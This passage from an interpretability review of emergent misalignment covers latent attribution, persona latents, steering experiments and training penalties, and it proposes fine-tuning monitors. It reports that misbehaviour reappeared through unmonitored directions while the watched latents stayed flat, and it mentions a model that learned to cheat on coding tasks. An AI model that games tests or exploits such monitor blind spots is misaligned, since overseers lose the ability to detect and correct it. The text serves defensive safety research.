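The two tests may also differ in difficulty. An answer can be harmless in many ways, so many edits might repair a misaligned model, whereas few would make a model's answers both coherent and malicious. Latents that pass the harder test would then often pass the easier one, but not the reverse. Training does remove misalignment easily. About 120 examples of secure code cut the misalignment score of a model trained on 6,000 insecure examples from 17.7% to 0.1%. A fairer comparison would select both groups of latents by the same test and check them on new questions.

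### Ranking latents by their effect on an answer

A latent can change a great deal during fine-tuning without affecting the behaviour of interest. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore rank latents by their estimated effect on an answer. For an atom d and an activation vector x at one token of the prompt, the attribution is

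−(g·d) × ((x − x̄)·d)

Here x̄ is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's log-loss. This loss is higher when the model gives the answer a lower probability. The second factor measures how far the activation is above or below average along the atom. The product estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation along the atom were set to its average.

Like the method that found the falling gates in Gemma 3, the formula can assign as much credit to a missing protective feature as to an active harmful one. The formula uses the signed projection on the atom and ignores the encoder and its nonlinearity.

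Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers that one model gave to the same prompts, and ranked latents by the difference in their attribution within each pair. The top 100 latents in this ranking included more that could steer a model toward or away from misalignment than the top 100 ranked by difference in activation. The top latent, which they called "provocative", raised misalignment by 53 percentage points. It also ranked first in a separate study of a model that wrongly validated users' beliefs.

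But the steering tests could detect only latents that drive misalignment, because they involved subtracting latents from the misaligned model and adding them to an aligned one. A protective latent would fail both tests even if the formula had ranked it correctly, so this work doesn't show how many of the important latents are protective.

The formula is also only a local approximation. It assumes the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual amount and the average, which is a poor assumption for a gate that switches on or off between them.

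### Replications in open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined both ends of the ranking in four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared models fine-tuned on bad advice with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter would largely cancel out.

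Most latents in both groups, the 200 that rose most and the 200 that fell most, had no obvious connection to alignment. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation rose, while latents for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. Steering fallen latents back up in models trained on bad medical advice reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 20.7% to 2.5% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 27.5% to 1.3% in Gemma 2 9B. The protective effect is therefore not limited to GPT-4o.

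Vetter and colleagues found less support for the claim that persona latents can both misalign a model and realign it. Subtracting the latents that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to realign misaligned models across subjects. The size of a latent's shift also did not predict how well it could misalign a model. Ranking latents by how much they shift is therefore a way to choose candidates, but each candidate still needs a steering test.

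### Limiting both kinds of change during training

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by restricting selected latents during fine-tuning. They started with the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most in Llama 3.1 8B, and tested whether each could misalign the original model and repair the misaligned one. All 20 latents in their main set did both, at least slightly. Some of these had fallen during fine-tuning, so latents do not divide strictly into drivers and protectors.

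During fine-tuning, they ran a frozen copy of the original model on the same text and added a penalty to the training loss:

Σ ReLU(z − z₀)² over the risen latents + Σ ReLU(z₀ − z)² over the fallen latents

Here z is a latent's activation in the model under training and z₀ is its activation in the frozen copy. If a latent from the risen group goes from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09, but if it falls to 0.1, the penalty is zero. If a latent from the fallen group drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16. The penalty therefore restricts each latent in only one direction, and it can penalize a drop in a feature even though every activation is non-negative.

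Ustaomeroglu and Qu wanted the model to keep learning the narrow task, usually giving bad advice, without becoming malicious elsewhere. They chose the latents from a model trained on financial advice and applied the penalty in six subjects. At one setting, it reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4% in relative terms.

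Restricting only the latents that rose or only those that fell worked less well than restricting both. This suggests that both changes matter, but each group alone also has fewer latents, and the method works better with more. Randomly swapping latents between the two groups is a better test of whether direction matters because it keeps the number at 20, and this also weakened the effect substantially.

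The protection did not last when training continued. After two passes through the data with a moderately strong penalty, about 32% of test answers were misaligned again. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 latents had hardly moved in the forbidden directions on the training text. Monitoring only those latents during training would therefore have revealed almost nothing wrong.

To locate the problem, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at the restricted layer with the original model's activations at each generated token. This removed the misalignment, although the later layers were unchanged. They then searched the same layer again and found other latents that could steer the model, with about 60% of the original set's average effect. Restricting these as well lowered misalignment but did not remove it. Training had apparently produced the same behaviour through other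 directions.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) blocks a small subspace instead of individual latents. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. This removal blocks changes in both directions, so the method can be used without knowing which features should rise or fall. The result is therefore good evidence that the subspace matters, but it can't distinguish losing a protective feature from gaining a harmful one.

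### An explanation from overlapping features

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on insecure code might strengthen a toxic feature. In superposition, feature directions overlap. If fine-tuning adds α units of an "insecure code" feature to an activation, the score of another feature changes by α times the cosine similarity between the two. The score of a toxic feature with a similarity of 0.2 therefore rises by 0.2α, even though no training example was toxic.

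To test this, they selected the 100 latents most correlated with insecure code and the 100 most correlated with toxic text, and measured how close the two groups were. In all five models, insecure-code latents were closer to toxic ones than secure-code latents were. But closeness did not predict the amount of misalignment across model families:

| Model | Similarity of insecure-code and toxic latents | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning |
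|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.21 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.17 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.14 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.17 | 81 |

The two quantities fall together within the Gemma family, but Llama has the highest similarity and only the fourth-highest count.

Minegishi and colleagues also removed the half of a mixed training set that lay closest to toxic latents. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a reduction of 34.5%, while removing a random half left 84. Filtering with a language model as judge left 59, so using the geometry worked only slightly better than having a judge read the examples. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, because they have not yet moved features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changes.

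The same formula could explain why protective features fall. If the assistant atom had a similarity of −0.2 with the bad-advice atom, its score would fall by 0.2α. Minegishi et al. compared the training data only with toxic features, so this prediction is untested. It would be easy to test with the latents that OpenAI and Vetter et al. have already identified.

### What a monitor should record

A monitor for fine-tuning should record the signed change in every latent, relative to the original model and, where possible, to a model trained on good data from the same field. If a person reads the results, they should see both the latents that rose most and those that fell most. Software can use all the rises and falls at once. For example, one baseline in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives a regression model the changes in all 256 latents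 of a small autoencoder.

A model's internal activations can change before misaligned behaviour appears. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona latent rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Wang and colleagues could also find the persona latents using only the fine-tuning examples, without the test questions. The toxic persona latent then ranked 58th among the latents that rose, and three sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. Researchers should also check whether the assistant latent appears at the bottom of this ranking, among the latents that fell most.

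*The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes measuring how far a model has drifted from its usual character by projecting its activations onto a single assistant direction. This would detect a fall in the assistant persona, but it could miss a rise in another persona that leaves the projection unchanged. In the gate above, adding 4 units of the toxic persona causes misbehaviour while the assistant amount stays at 2, so a monitor should track both personas.

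It should also keep the scores from before the nonlinearity, because inhibition can hold a latent at zero. BLOCK-EM's results are a reason to keep some measurements out of the training objective and to search for new latents as training continues.

A fall in the assistant latent also has more than one possible explanation. OpenAI speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to represent distinct personas. Training a model to play a harmless character, such as a cheerful pirate, would help distinguish between these explanations. If the assistant latent fell but the model could still play other characters well, the fall would look more like a change of persona than damage.

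These analyses cover GPT-4o and open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters, mostly after brief fine-tuning that produced obvious, already known misbehaviour. It is unclear how well the results apply to newer models, longer training or misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

No one has settled whether the protective features subtract from misalignment or gate it, either. The four-condition test for interactions could help, using the toxic persona latent and the assistant latent as the two concepts. The test should measure the log-probability of malicious answers, because the misalignment score cannot fall below zero. If the assistant latent acts through a gate, restoring it should lower that log-probability more when the toxic persona latent is active than when it is inactive.
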